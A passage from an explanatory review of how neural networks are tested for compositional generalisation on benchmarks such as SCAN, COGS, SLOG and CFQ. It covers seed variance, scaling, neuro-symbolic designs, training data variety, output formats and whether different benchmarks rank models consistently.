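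If researchers report one run per network, variation like this can reverse a ranking. The following scores are invented, but have the same averages as Kim and Linzen's smaller and larger Transformers on COGS, and a similar spread:

| Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 28% | 33% | 35% | 36% | 43% | 35% | 43% |
| Larger | 3% | 5% | 8% | 15% | 69% | 20% | 69% |

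Picking one run of each network at random gives 25 possible comparisons. The larger network wins the five that include its 69% run, so a paper with one run per network has a one-in-five chance of ranking them the wrong way round. A paper that reported the best of each network's five runs would put the larger network first. The best run shows that this design can reach 69%, but it is a poor guide to the score another researcher would get from training the network once.

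### When scale is enough

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, give the clearest case for ordinary networks. They used fully connected networks, a plainer design than any of those above, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Their tasks consist of modules. Each module is a table of weights Θ, and a task combines up to K of the M modules into one small network:

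f(x) = Ω · ReLU(z₁Θ₁x + z₂Θ₂x + … )

Here x is a list of input numbers, z gives the weight of each chosen module, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. The trained network receives x and a description of the task, and must predict f(x). Even with equal weights, there are 560 ways to choose three modules out of 16, and the number of tasks grows exponentially with K. Redhardt and colleagues trained networks on some of the tasks and tested them on the rest.

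Redhardt and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks and with the size of the network. The number of training tasks needed for a good score grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks explained 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs with each of the six ways of describing the task, one of which was to give examples of inputs and outputs. Transformers needed less data than the fully connected networks.

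The result depends on what the training tasks cover. It doesn't hold if a module never appears in training, or if some modules appear only with one another. In the second case, Redhardt and colleagues prove that different sets of modules can produce identical training data, so the data don't determine the correct outputs on unseen tasks. Accuracy also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

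They also prove that a network can approximate any such family of tasks with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. They do not prove that training will find this compact solution. The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was more confidently titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*. The tasks are synthetic because the experiment must control which modules occur together, and nobody knows the equivalent modules for ordinary text. On CFQ, *-CFQ* (2020) found that additional training data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every training set size.

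### Networks built for composition

Some researchers have built compositional structure into the network instead of relying on scale. Many of their designs target SCAN and start from the observation that a word's meaning, such as "jump" for JUMP, is separate from the pattern it fits into, such as "x twice" for "x x". One network from 2019 represents each word in two ways, one for its meaning and one for its role in the order of the output. Another, the equivariant network, is built so that swapping one verb for another in the input always swaps the matching actions in the output, but its designers have to specify which words and actions correspond.

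Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*, went further and let the network control a small program. The program has seven operations, such as reading the next word, replacing words with actions, and joining finished pieces, and a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. For "jump twice", the program can replace "jump" with JUMP and then join the result to itself. At each step the network chooses an operation and its inputs, such as the actions that replace a word or the pieces to join, and the program carries it out. Designs that combine neural networks with explicit rules or programs are called neuro-symbolic.

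These networks' accuracies on SCAN and PCFG SET are below. The training data for the "around right" split omits that phrase but includes "around left" and "opposite right".

| Network | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, "around right" | SCAN, length | PCFG SET, systematicity | PCFG SET, productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with a stack but no fixed operations | 0% | 0.3% | 17% | – | – |
| Separate meaning and order, 2019 | 98.8% | 83.2% | 20.3% | – | – |
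| Equivariant network, 2020 | 99.1% | 92.0% | 15.9% | – | – |
| Stack machine of Chen and colleagues, 2020 | 100% | 100% | 100% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Recursive machine of Li and colleagues, 2022 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The stack machine reached 100% on every SCAN split in all five runs. Part of this success comes from a component that groups words by the operations they trigger, so that "twice" and "thrice" fall into the same category. Without this component, it scored 100% in two runs and about 20% in the other three. In the failed runs, it could parse "jump around right thrice" as "jump around" applied to "right thrice", which gives 16 actions instead of 24. A network that parsed commands this way could still get every training command right.

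The main objection to such networks is that their designers have fitted them to SCAN. The stack machine's scores on PCFG SET support this. Li and colleagues adapted its code to the task and found that its operations couldn't represent functions that take two strings, and that the larger vocabulary and longer sequences made it harder to train. It also got about 0% on HINT. Competitors obtained these scores with someone else's design, but their explanation for them doesn't depend on tuning.

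Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested the objection on CFQ. They adapted and tuned the network that handles meaning and order separately, but it did not do significantly better than general-purpose networks on the MCD splits. Pretraining did significantly improve scores on those splits. It also brought T5, an ordinary Transformer from Google, close to a perfect score on SCAN's "jump" split, although it lowered accuracy on the length split by 8.5 points on average.

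Li and colleagues built a recursive machine in reply to the objection. One part recognises the symbols in the input, a second arranges them in a tree, and a third learns a short program for each symbol. The machine then computes the answer from the bottom of the tree up. It needs less knowledge of the particular task than the stack machine, and on HINT it averaged 90% with typed symbols, against 62% for the Transformer. But the answers in SCAN, PCFG SET and HINT can all be computed up a tree with fixed rules, and the machine is built to work this way. Li and colleagues expect difficulties with real-world tasks, because their programs give one output per input, while a sentence can have several good translations.

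A looser combination avoids some of this rigidity. For their own tests on questions written by people, Shaw and colleagues combined T5 with a parser that learns grammar rules. The parser answers when its rules cover the question, and T5 answers when they don't. This works because the parser is often more accurate than T5 on the questions its rules cover, especially when those questions differ from the training data.

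*Neuro-symbolic NLP* (Chatzikyriakidis and Lappin, 2026), a survey of such systems for language, reaches a similar conclusion. Building grammatical structure into a network's layers or training typically adds only 1% to 2% on general language tests, and the gain shrinks as training data grows. Systems with a separate symbolic module have done considerably better in the cases it reviews. Built-in structure can also help a great deal on tests of composition when it matches the rules the test requires. Separate modules are hard to scale because exact reasoning over rules takes a lot of computation as the programs grow, and few researchers have tried them with models as large as today's.

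## How much do the training data and the output format decide?

An ordinary Transformer trained on data with more verbs can match some of the networks that researchers designed for SCAN's "jump" split. Changing the training examples or the format of the correct answers has also reduced other failures that looked like limits of a network.

### More verbs in SCAN

The training set of the "jump" split combines only three verbs, "walk", "run" and "look", with words like "twice". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added new verbs such as "swim" and "clap", which followed the same rules and each had its own action. They removed original commands to keep the training set within its original size of about 13,200 commands. "Jump" still appeared only as a bare command, and the test set did not change.

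The accuracy of both an LSTM and a Transformer rose to nearly 100% as the number of verbs increased. Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023), in *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, found the same effect with a three-layer Transformer, which averaged 3.5% on the original "jump" split, 77% with twice as many primitives and 99.7% with 20 times as many.

Zhou and colleagues enlarged the training set along with the vocabulary, so they separated the two effects on the "around right" split. Doubling the primitives and enlarging the data to match raised accuracy from 20% to 73%. Using 20 times the original primitives, with a training set the same size as for the doubled vocabulary, raised it to 96%, and the full enlarged set raised it to 99%. The variety of primitives therefore accounted for most of the gain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that variety makes memorising harder because every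 new verb adds more commands to memorise, whereas the rule for "twice" stays the same. On GeoQuery, where people wrote the questions, their gains were only about five points.

Patel and colleagues found that the network's internal vector for "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs as the vocabulary grew. Lake and Baroni had found "jump" far from the other verbs in their networks, so the extra verbs seem to help a network represent "jump" as a member of a class. But the verbs have to occur in enough different commands. When a tenth of the verbs had 500 composed examples each and most had only one, the Transformer failed again.

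Patel and colleagues also tested whether a network keeps what it has learned from a large vocabulary. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs and then on the original SCAN data. It did very poorly on "jump" when they let all its weights change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect when they froze everything except the layers that represent words and choose output symbols. The network evidently had usable rules after the first stage, and further training on only a few verbs damaged them.

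The same researchers also ran the test in reverse on COGS, whose training set has 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names. They removed part of this vocabulary while keeping the training set at 2,500 examples, and accuracy on the held-out words fell. Vocabulary size therefore partly explains why lexical generalisation differs between SCAN and COGS. Ordinary networks have some tendency to generalise from one example of a word, but it is weaker than that of the specialised networks, which can do so even with SCAN's three verbs.

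### Variable numbers and word order in COGS

*ReCOGS*, by Wu, Manning and Potts, keeps the vocabulary of COGS but changes its formulas. Many formulas can express the same meaning, and COGS accepts only one of them as correct. The first change was to remove symbols that carry no information. A network writes a variable such as x3 as three symbols, "x", an underscore and "3", and the first two are the same for every variable. Without them, the Transformer's accuracy on names that appeared only as subjects in training and as objects in testing rose from 74% to 92%.

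The likely reason is that "x" follows a comma 44,846 times in the training formulas, while "Emma", the most common name, does so only 4,279 times. To write `roll.theme(x2,Lina)`, a network must overcome a strong bias towards writing "x" after the comma.

The deeper-nesting cases contain variable numbers that the networks never saw in training. To address this, Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered their variables, which exposed the networks to long outputs and high numbers but no deeper nesting. Both the LSTM and the Transformer then far surpassed the best published scores on these cases. The networks had failed earlier mostly because they could not produce long outputs with unfamiliar symbols.

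The hardest case was "the cake on the table" as a subject, where nearly all earlier networks had scored 0%. These are the formulas for a training sentence and a test sentence, where `nmod` marks a phrase that modifies a noun:

- "Emma ate the cake on the table": `*cake(x3); *table(x6); eat.agent(x1,Emma) AND eat.theme(x1,x3) AND cake.nmod.on(x3,x6)`
- "The cake on the table burned": `*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1,x4) AND burn.theme(x5,x1)`

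In the second formula, the modifier comes right after the semicolon, before the verb, and its first variable is x1. Neither happens in training, because modified nouns there are always objects and come late in the sentence. The networks learned both patterns. None of their outputs had a modifier right after the semicolon, and the variables in their modifiers always came from positions seen in training.

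Wu and colleagues tried several additions to the training data that would break these regularities without putting a prepositional phrase in a subject. One moved objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent", and another scattered "um" among the words. They also added participial phrases such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze", in which a verb form modifies the noun. These are the average accuracies on the "cake on the table" case over 20 runs:

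| Addition to the training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Objects at the front of the sentence | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| Objects at the front, and filler words | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Participial phrases with a label of their own, `acl` | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| Participial phrases with the label `nmod` | 88.7% | 82.7% |

They then built ReCOGS, a revised dataset that includes the first two additions, the longer examples and the shorter variable names. It also replaces word positions with random numbers, so "Mia ate a cake" might become `Mia(3); cake(21); eat(6) AND agent(6,3) AND theme(6,21)`. The scoring accepts any order of the terms and any consistent renumbering. On the "cake on the table" case, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%.

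ReCOGS was harder than COGS overall. Both networks improved significantly when Wu and colleagues restored the position-based numbers, because a network could use word order to work out which variable came next. The original numbering had therefore made some of the task easier, while blocking one case completely.

A format can also raise scores by leaving out part of the meaning. A 2022 version of COGS without variables represents "A zebra needs to walk" as `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. The formula doesn't specify that the two zebras are the same animal, so it can also mean that a zebra needs some zebra to walk. Networks scored much better on this version, but Wu and colleagues consider the high scores partly illusory.

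One reviewer worried that researchers would keep reformatting the data to gain a few points. Wu and colleagues accept the risk but argue that reformatting is informative if the new formulas mean exactly the same as the old ones. Improvements then show which representations suit networks, and failures that persist in every format probably point to deeper limits. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) argues that the Transformer architecture should be capable of the whole task, including the structural cases, and that the problem lies in learning it.

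### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues doubted that numbering and word order explained the gains from participial phrases. Wu and colleagues had put the phrases in both subjects and objects. If the obstacle was that modifiers never came early in a formula, participial phrases in subjects alone should remove it. Moisio and colleagues tried this with a Transformer:

| Where participial phrases occur in training | With their own label, `acl` | With the label `nmod` |
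|---|---|---|
| Subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |
| Subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |

With the shared label, "painting" behaves like another preposition, so the network has in effect been trained on prepositional phrases in subjects. With a separate label, the gain nearly disappears unless the phrases also occur in objects. Moisio and colleagues conclude that the objects matter because the network learns from them that the same kinds of phrase can fill both positions.

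The relevant property is type diversity, the number of different ways, or constructors, for building a phrase of a given type. "A cat" and "the mice" come from the same constructor, which joins a determiner to a noun, while "a cat on a mat" comes from another. A word counts as a constructor of its word class, so adding "swim" to SCAN increases the type diversity of verbs. COGS has about 400 constructors for nouns but only three for noun phrases: simple phrases, names and phrases with a prepositional phrase. This imbalance could explain why its structural cases are harder than its lexical ones.

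To test the idea, Moisio and colleagues regenerated COGS with a broader grammar and added constructors one step at a time. Prepositional phrases still occurred only in objects during training. The rows below give the Transformer's accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects, over 12 random seeds. Each row keeps the additions of the rows above it.

| Training data | Example of the added material | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
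|---|---|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, names, and prepositional phrases in objects | "a cat on a mat" | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| + participial phrases in subjects | "A dog eating a bone saw …" | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| + participial phrases in objects | "… saw a cat chasing a mouse" | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| + adjectives | "a big dog" | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| + relative clauses | "a small mouse that walked" | 55.4% | 18.2 |
| + plurals | "big dogs" | 69.3% | 12.7 |
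| + verb tenses | "a small mouse that will walk" | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| + two artificial noun phrase structures | "the dog a2 a deck" | 92.4% | 1.9 |

The additions also made the training set about 60% larger. To check whether size alone could explain the gains, Moisio and colleagues added 60% more sentences to the original data, made by swapping words in existing ones. For example, "Mary saw a cat on a mat" could become "Emma painted a cup on a table". Accuracy went from 2.1% to 1.7%, so more sentences of the same kinds did not help.

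Verb tenses are a second control. They don't make the noun phrases more varied, so the hypothesis predicts no gain, and the four points they added are less than half the standard deviation. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because the artificial phrases have the same shape as prepositional phrases (a noun followed by a linking word and another noun phrase) and differ only in their words and label. The researchers made the additions in one fixed order, so the table also can't show how much each would contribute alone.

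Variety also matters more than quantity in experiments with images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations after training on four times as much data of the same kind, but training on more values and combinations helped. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports a similar result for networks that generate images. At a fixed dataset size, covering more combinations raised accuracy, but adding more samples of each did not.

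### 120 versions of SCAN

COGS has only one usable structural case, so Moisio and colleagues used SCAN to compare lexical and structural generalisation under equal conditions. They held out one constructor at each of three levels. Each constructor appeared in a single simple command in training and in longer commands in the test.

- For verbs, they held out "jump" and added 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 invented verbs.
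- For phrases that combine a verb with a direction, they held out "opposite" and added 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 new patterns. One was "avaa", which makes "walk avaa left" mean LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
- For patterns that rearrange three phrases, they held out "vp2vp3vp1", which carries out the second phrase, then the third, then the first. They added 0, 4, 8 or 16 others.

Combining these numbers in every way gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 training sets. The researchers kept the sets about the same size, except for the one with no additions, and trained a Transformer on each with 14 random seeds, for 1,680 runs in total.

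At every level, accuracy was about 0–3% when that type had little diversity and rose to about 60–90% when it had a lot. This rise did not differ significantly between the lexical and structural cases. Earlier findings that structural generalisation is harder for Transformers may therefore reflect datasets with many words and few structures. However, the comparison is limited because each new SCAN structure has its own marker word, such as "opposite" or "avaa", so learning one resembles learning a new word. In COGS, by contrast, prepositional phrases have three possible markers, and the network has to move a whole phrase to a new position in the sentence.

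Adding variety at one level sometimes affected accuracy at another. With only ten new verbs and no new three-phrase patterns, increasing the number of direction patterns from 0 to 90 raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%. With 90 new verbs, the same increase lowered it from 93% to 76%. Since the training sets had a fixed size, adding patterns left fewer examples of each verb.

### SLOG and the order of the output

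COGS can make a network look better at composition than it is, because most of its cases are lexical. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends it to 17 structural cases with 1,000 test sentences each. The new cases include relative clauses in subjects ("The cat that froze smiled") and questions about a recipient ("Who did Noah give the cake to?"). In response to *ReCOGS*, *SLOG* adds standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training data, so that modifiers also occur early in a formula. Its scoring ignores the order of terms and the choice of variable numbers.

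The Transformers still did poorly in 2023. None averaged more than 40.6%, whether trained from scratch or pretrained, although all had scored at least 78% on COGS. The AM-Parser, a system that builds a formula by following the grammatical structure of the sentence, reached 70.8%. The results varied greatly with where the modified noun stood:

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5, pretrained | LLaMA, pretrained | AM-Parser |
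|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% | 100.0% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% | 77.9% |
| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% |

In the last two sentences, "the mat" or "a mat" separates words that belong together. The Transformers tended to connect neighbouring words, so for "A cat on the mat froze" they often produced a formula in which the mat froze. The 0% in the last row suggests that the numbering in COGS was not the only obstacle, because the standalone phrases had already put modifiers in early positions.

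Long outputs remained a separate problem. SLOG's longest training formula has 229 symbols, and on more deeply nested sentences no Transformer got a formula longer than that right. Nesting itself was also hard. When sentences had clauses inside clauses, as in "the horse that the dog that the man loved chased", all three Transformers scored 0% on new depths, even if the formula was no longer than the longest in training.

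Moisio and colleagues applied their changes to 13 of SLOG's cases, leaving out the three with deeper nesting and one that Transformers already solve. Average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%, mostly because of more varied noun phrases. Adjectives, participial phrases and plurals raised accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects from nearly zero to about 35%, and on a shallower kind of clause nesting from nearly zero to about 80%. Accuracy on relative clauses in subjects rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

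The order of the output mattered most for questions about a recipient, such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" The two formulas below, shown with some terms omitted, have the same meaning. In both, the question mark stands for the person asked about.

- Order of the sentence: `return(v0) AND Theme(v0,v2) AND Recipient(v0,?) AND jacket(v2)`
- Order of the new grammar: `jacket(v2) AND return(v0) AND Theme(v0,v2) AND Recipient(v0,?)`

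In the training questions, whenever a network had to fill a role before its noun had appeared in the formula, the answer was the question mark. A network that has learned this writes `Theme(v0,?)` in the first order, because the jacket has not appeared yet. In the second order, the jacket already has a variable. Switching to that order cut the share of outputs with more than one question mark from 63.2% to 18.1%. The scoring ignored order in both cases, so the drop came from a change in what the networks learned. The new order didn't help everywhere, and the score on relative clauses in subjects fell back to 0%.

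### Why compound divergence rose with accuracy

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises, and concluded that compound divergence seems to capture the core difficulty of compositional generalisation for the networks they tested. *-CFQ* reports the same pattern in networks built for composition. Moisio and colleagues measured both compound and atom divergence in their SCAN training sets and found that accuracy instead rose with compound divergence at all three levels, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Accuracy also rose with atom divergence. They argue that compound divergence is too vague to be a general measure of difficulty, because a high value can mean either that the test demands more or that the training data offer broader support.

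Keysers and colleagues split one fixed pool of examples in different ways, so a higher divergence meant the test had more combinations missing from training. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and added constructors to the training set. Divergence compares shares in the training and test sets, and every new verb in training reduces the share of the old ones.

Suppose the training and test sets start with identical shares of every atom and compound, so both divergences are 0. In an extreme case, nine-tenths of the training set is then replaced with examples that contain none of the test's atoms or compounds. Every shared item falls to a tenth of its former share of the training set, so the Chernoff coefficient for compounds becomes 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79 and compound divergence rises to 0.21. By this measure the test is now more compositional, even though it contains no new combinations.

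Atom divergence in the same example rises to 1 − 0.1^0.5 ≈ 0.68, far above the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set for their splits. The SCAN training sets of Moisio and colleagues almost certainly exceed the limit too, since the "jump" split already has an atom divergence of 0.08 and the new verbs never occur in the test. The results therefore don't contradict the finding on CFQ, where the atom distribution was nearly the same in training and test. They do count against the broader claim about the core difficulty, especially as Keysers and colleagues reported that the correlation held even in splits with quite different atoms. Divergence values can help to rank splits of one dataset, but they can't show which of two datasets with different vocabularies is harder.

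*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) proposes a measure that avoids this dilution. It treats the correct output as a graph and looks for connected groups of two to four elements that never occur in training. A test item that contains such a group should be hard. Adding verbs to the training data reduces the share of the old groups, but it can't create unseen groups in the test. However, a plain count of unseen groups wouldn't explain the gains from added verbs, because "jump twice" is absent from training with or without 90 extra verbs.

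## Do different benchmarks rank models the same way?

If two benchmarks both measure compositional generalisation, they should usually rank models the same way, even if one is harder than the other. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, tested this on SCAN, COGS and two other datasets and found that it mostly doesn't hold.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that it matters for AI because users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on a particular mathematics benchmark.

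One way to check construct validity is to compare tests. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a test's scores should correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) point out in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that two reasoning benchmarks may correlate poorly because one is invalid, or because they test different but equally valid senses of "reasoning". "Compositional" also has several senses, so a test of longer inputs and a test of new word combinations need not agree perfectly. A researcher who reports either score simply as "compositional generalisation" assumes that the two tests agree.

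### Concurrence and Kendall's rank correlation

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, introduced a measure of agreement called concurrence. They take a set of model designs, train and test each one on both benchmarks, and correlate the two lists of scores:

concurrence(D₁, D₂) = corr(P₁, P₂)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the scores of the same designs on benchmarks D₁ and D₂. Sun and colleagues mainly use Kendall's rank correlation, τ, which depends only on the order of the models:

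τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, here are the scores for four of the models that Sun and colleagues tested. BART, like T5, is a pretrained Transformer.

| Model | GeoQuery, template split | Spider, template split | SCAN, length split |
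|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 46.5% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| Transformer | 56.7% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| BART | 77.1% | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| T5 | 91.0% | 39.6% | 14.1% |

GeoQuery and Spider put all six pairs of the four models in the same order, so Kendall's τ is 6/6 = 1, even though Spider is much harder. On SCAN, T5 still ranks above BART and BART above the Transformer, but the LSTM, which is last on GeoQuery, comes first. This reverses the three pairs that include the LSTM, so τ between GeoQuery and SCAN is (3 − 3)/6 = 0.

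### The 2023 comparison

Sun and colleagues tested T5, BART, three models trained from scratch (a left-to-right LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a Transformer), and Neural-BTG, which was designed for composition and combines a parser with a neural translator. They trained each model on 18 splits, some random and some compositional, of two generated datasets (SCAN and COGS) and two with questions written by people (GeoQuery and Spider). They used three random seeds per split, or five for the LSTMs.

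Sun and colleagues scored exact matches after removing harmless differences, mostly in spacing. T5 scored 82.9% on the COGS generalisation set, the best of the six models, but would have scored 0% without this step. On Spider, the official scorer gives both LSTMs and the Transformer 0% on the random split, because special symbols in their outputs make the queries invalid. Sun and colleagues' more uniform rule gives them 33% to 43%.

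These are average accuracies on some of the splits, in per cent:

| Split | LSTM, left to right | LSTM, both directions | Transformer | T5 | BART | Neural-BTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGS, generalisation set | 21.3 | 14.8 | 56.1 | 82.9 | 78.6 | 2.8 |
| SCAN, random | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 99.1 | 12.3 |
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 95.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 61.1 | 34.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 8.9 |
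| SCAN, first MCD split | 5.9 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 24.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 35.8 | 37.1 | 37.9 | 54.1 | 48.2 | 36.9 |
| Spider, TMCD | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 47.2 | 31.2 | 5.5 |
| Spider, length | 12.7 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 35.4 | 7.4 | 14.0 |

T5 and BART differ by four points on COGS but by about 95 on SCAN's "jump" split. BART ranks second on COGS and GeoQuery, but last on SCAN's first MCD split and on Spider's length split.

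The average concurrence between two different splits was 0.22. Sun and colleagues also measured each split's concurrence with itself, using different training runs of the same models. This averaged 0.76, short of 1 only because scores vary with the seed. Liu and colleagues had treated values above 0.8 as high, but since even a split's concurrence with itself averaged less than that, Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed it.

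Five of those ten pairs combine a random split with a compositional one. For example, GeoQuery's random split had a concurrence of 0.84 with Spider's template split. This is some evidence against the idea that compositional splits measure a separate ability, because a random split predicted how models ranked on a compositional split better than most other compositional splits did.

### What the agreement depends on

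Sun and colleagues grouped the pairs to find out what makes two rankings similar:

| Pairs of splits | Average concurrence |
|---|---|
| Both from datasets written by people | 0.54 |
| Both from generated datasets | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| Same dataset, different splitting methods | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same splitting method | 0.32 |
| Length splits of different datasets | 0.16 |

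The source of the data mattered slightly more than the splitting method, which is supposed to define the kind of composition being tested. This is clearest for the length splits, which all four datasets have. The concurrence between them ranged from −0.09 (SCAN and GeoQuery) to 0.54 (COGS and GeoQuery).

The contrast between natural and generated data is harder to interpret because there were only two datasets of each kind. COGS is generated, but its task, like that of the natural datasets, is to turn a sentence into a formal version. It also had the highest average concurrence with the other datasets, 0.36. Part of the gap may therefore come from SCAN, the only one of the four with a different kind of task.

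Model rankings can change with the task even when the data stay the same. *Jump to better conclusions* created the NACS dataset by reversing SCAN, so that the network reads the actions and writes the command. On SCAN, a network can translate almost word by word without keeping track of what it has already written, and the reversed task prevents this. Sun and colleagues found that BART scored 67.6% on the "jump" split of NACS, against 0.4% on SCAN's. The NACS and SCAN rankings had little in common except on the length splits, where the concurrence was 0.73 and no model scored above 16% on either dataset.

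The pretraining data for T5 and BART may also have included the held-out combinations. To remove this advantage, Sun and colleagues replaced words in the datasets with meaningless strings, either random letters or alternating consonants and vowels. With the consonant-vowel strings, accuracy on COGS fell from 82.9% to 50.0% for T5 and from 78.6% to 44.5% for BART, while the Transformer trained from scratch stayed at about 57% and ranked first. T5 still scored 99.7% on the ordinary COGS test set, so it could learn to use the new words.

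The new vocabulary changed the rankings but made them only slightly more consistent. The concurrence between a split and its own altered version was 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery, about 0.6 on COGS and below 0.3 on SCAN's "turn left" split. Average concurrence among the altered splits fell from 0.49 to 0.41, but without SCAN it rose from 0.63 to 0.66. More pairs passed the 0.7 threshold, and Sun and colleagues conclude that controlling vocabulary helps, at least for datasets that share a notion of compositionality.

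### How firm is the result?

Six models are few for comparing rankings. They can be ranked in 720 ways, and 20 of these give a τ above 0.7 with any given ranking. If the 153 pairs of rankings were all unrelated, about four would therefore exceed 0.7 by chance. A single high or low τ is weak evidence of how similarly two benchmarks rank models. The 153 values are also not independent, because the same six models appear in every pair.

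Noise also lowers the τ values. Ranking the six models by average score gives the same order on the template splits of GeoQuery and Spider, which would mean τ = 1. Sun and colleagues report 0.74, probably because their calculation includes the variation between training runs. But noise can't explain most of the disagreement, since the average τ of 0.22 is far below the 0.76 for a split compared with itself.

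Many of the scores are also close to zero. Five of the six models scored between 0.0% and 0.4% on "jump", so their order there is mostly luck. Scores this low can also produce agreement between splits. One of the ten high values, 0.76, is between SCAN's template split and Spider's length split, although five models scored 1.1% or less on the SCAN split.

Sun and colleagues checked for this problem by correlating the concurrence of each pair of splits with the pair's average accuracy, and found almost no relation (r = 0.026). A weakness of this check is that a pair with one very easy split and one very hard one has an average accuracy near 50%, the same as a pair of medium difficulty.

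The choice of correlation matters for the same reason. Pearson's correlation measures how close the scores lie to a straight line, so it gives large differences more weight than tiny ones. The study's average scores on "jump" and GeoQuery's template split have a Kendall's τ of about 0.5 and a Pearson correlation of about 0.8. The Pearson correlation is higher almost entirely because of T5, which did far better than the other models on "jump" and also did best on GeoQuery.

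The benchmarks' rankings agree much more on the top model than on the others. T5 had the highest average score of the six models on 15 of the 18 splits and tied for first on another. It lost only on SCAN's random and length splits. Someone comparing two of the other five models could easily have reached opposite conclusions on different benchmarks.

### Agreement in question answering

Different benchmarks can rank models similarly. Liu and colleagues compared 20 model designs from 2016 to 2020 on 32 benchmarks in which a network answers questions about a passage. Rankings on six benchmarks written by people mostly had a concurrence of 0.8 or more (range 0.69 to 0.94), although some tested arithmetic and others tested combining facts. Even a benchmark generated from a database of facts, with no natural sentences, ranked the designs much as the popular dataset SQuAD did.

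One exception was bAbI, a set of generated short stories with questions, where models scored either near-perfectly or near chance. *Dyna-bAbI* (Tamari, Richardson and colleagues, 2021) built harder versions that combine skills in new ways. For example, a model might learn to track objects from some stories and interpret pronouns from others, then get questions that require both. On seven of the original tasks, the Pearson correlation between models' scores and their SQuAD scores was between −0.40 and 0.08. On a test that mixed the seven, it was 0.92, with a Kendall's τ of 0.78.

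A generated test of composition can rank models much as a natural benchmark like SQuAD does, though SQuAD does not test composition. Half of the 20 designs were pretrained, and pretraining helped on both tests, so it may explain much of the agreement. Only two of the six models Sun and colleagues tested were pretrained, and those two behaved very differently on SCAN.

### Do gains on SCAN carry over to translation?

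Researchers often use an artificial test in the hope that improvements on it will help with real tasks. Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, tested whether this happens. They gave a Transformer a learned gate that controls how much attention contributes to each layer, then tried several ways of making the network focus on nearby words. The best version, which also learned a bias based on the distance between words, raised accuracy on the "jump" test from 3.4% to 43.0%.

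On German-to-English translation, with plenty of training data, the same version had a BLEU score of 34.66, and the ordinary Transformer had 34.64. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Other versions that did better than the ordinary Transformer on "jump" did worse on translation. The version that replaced attention with convolutions reached 25.7% on "jump" but scored more than one BLEU point below the ordinary Transformer on translation.

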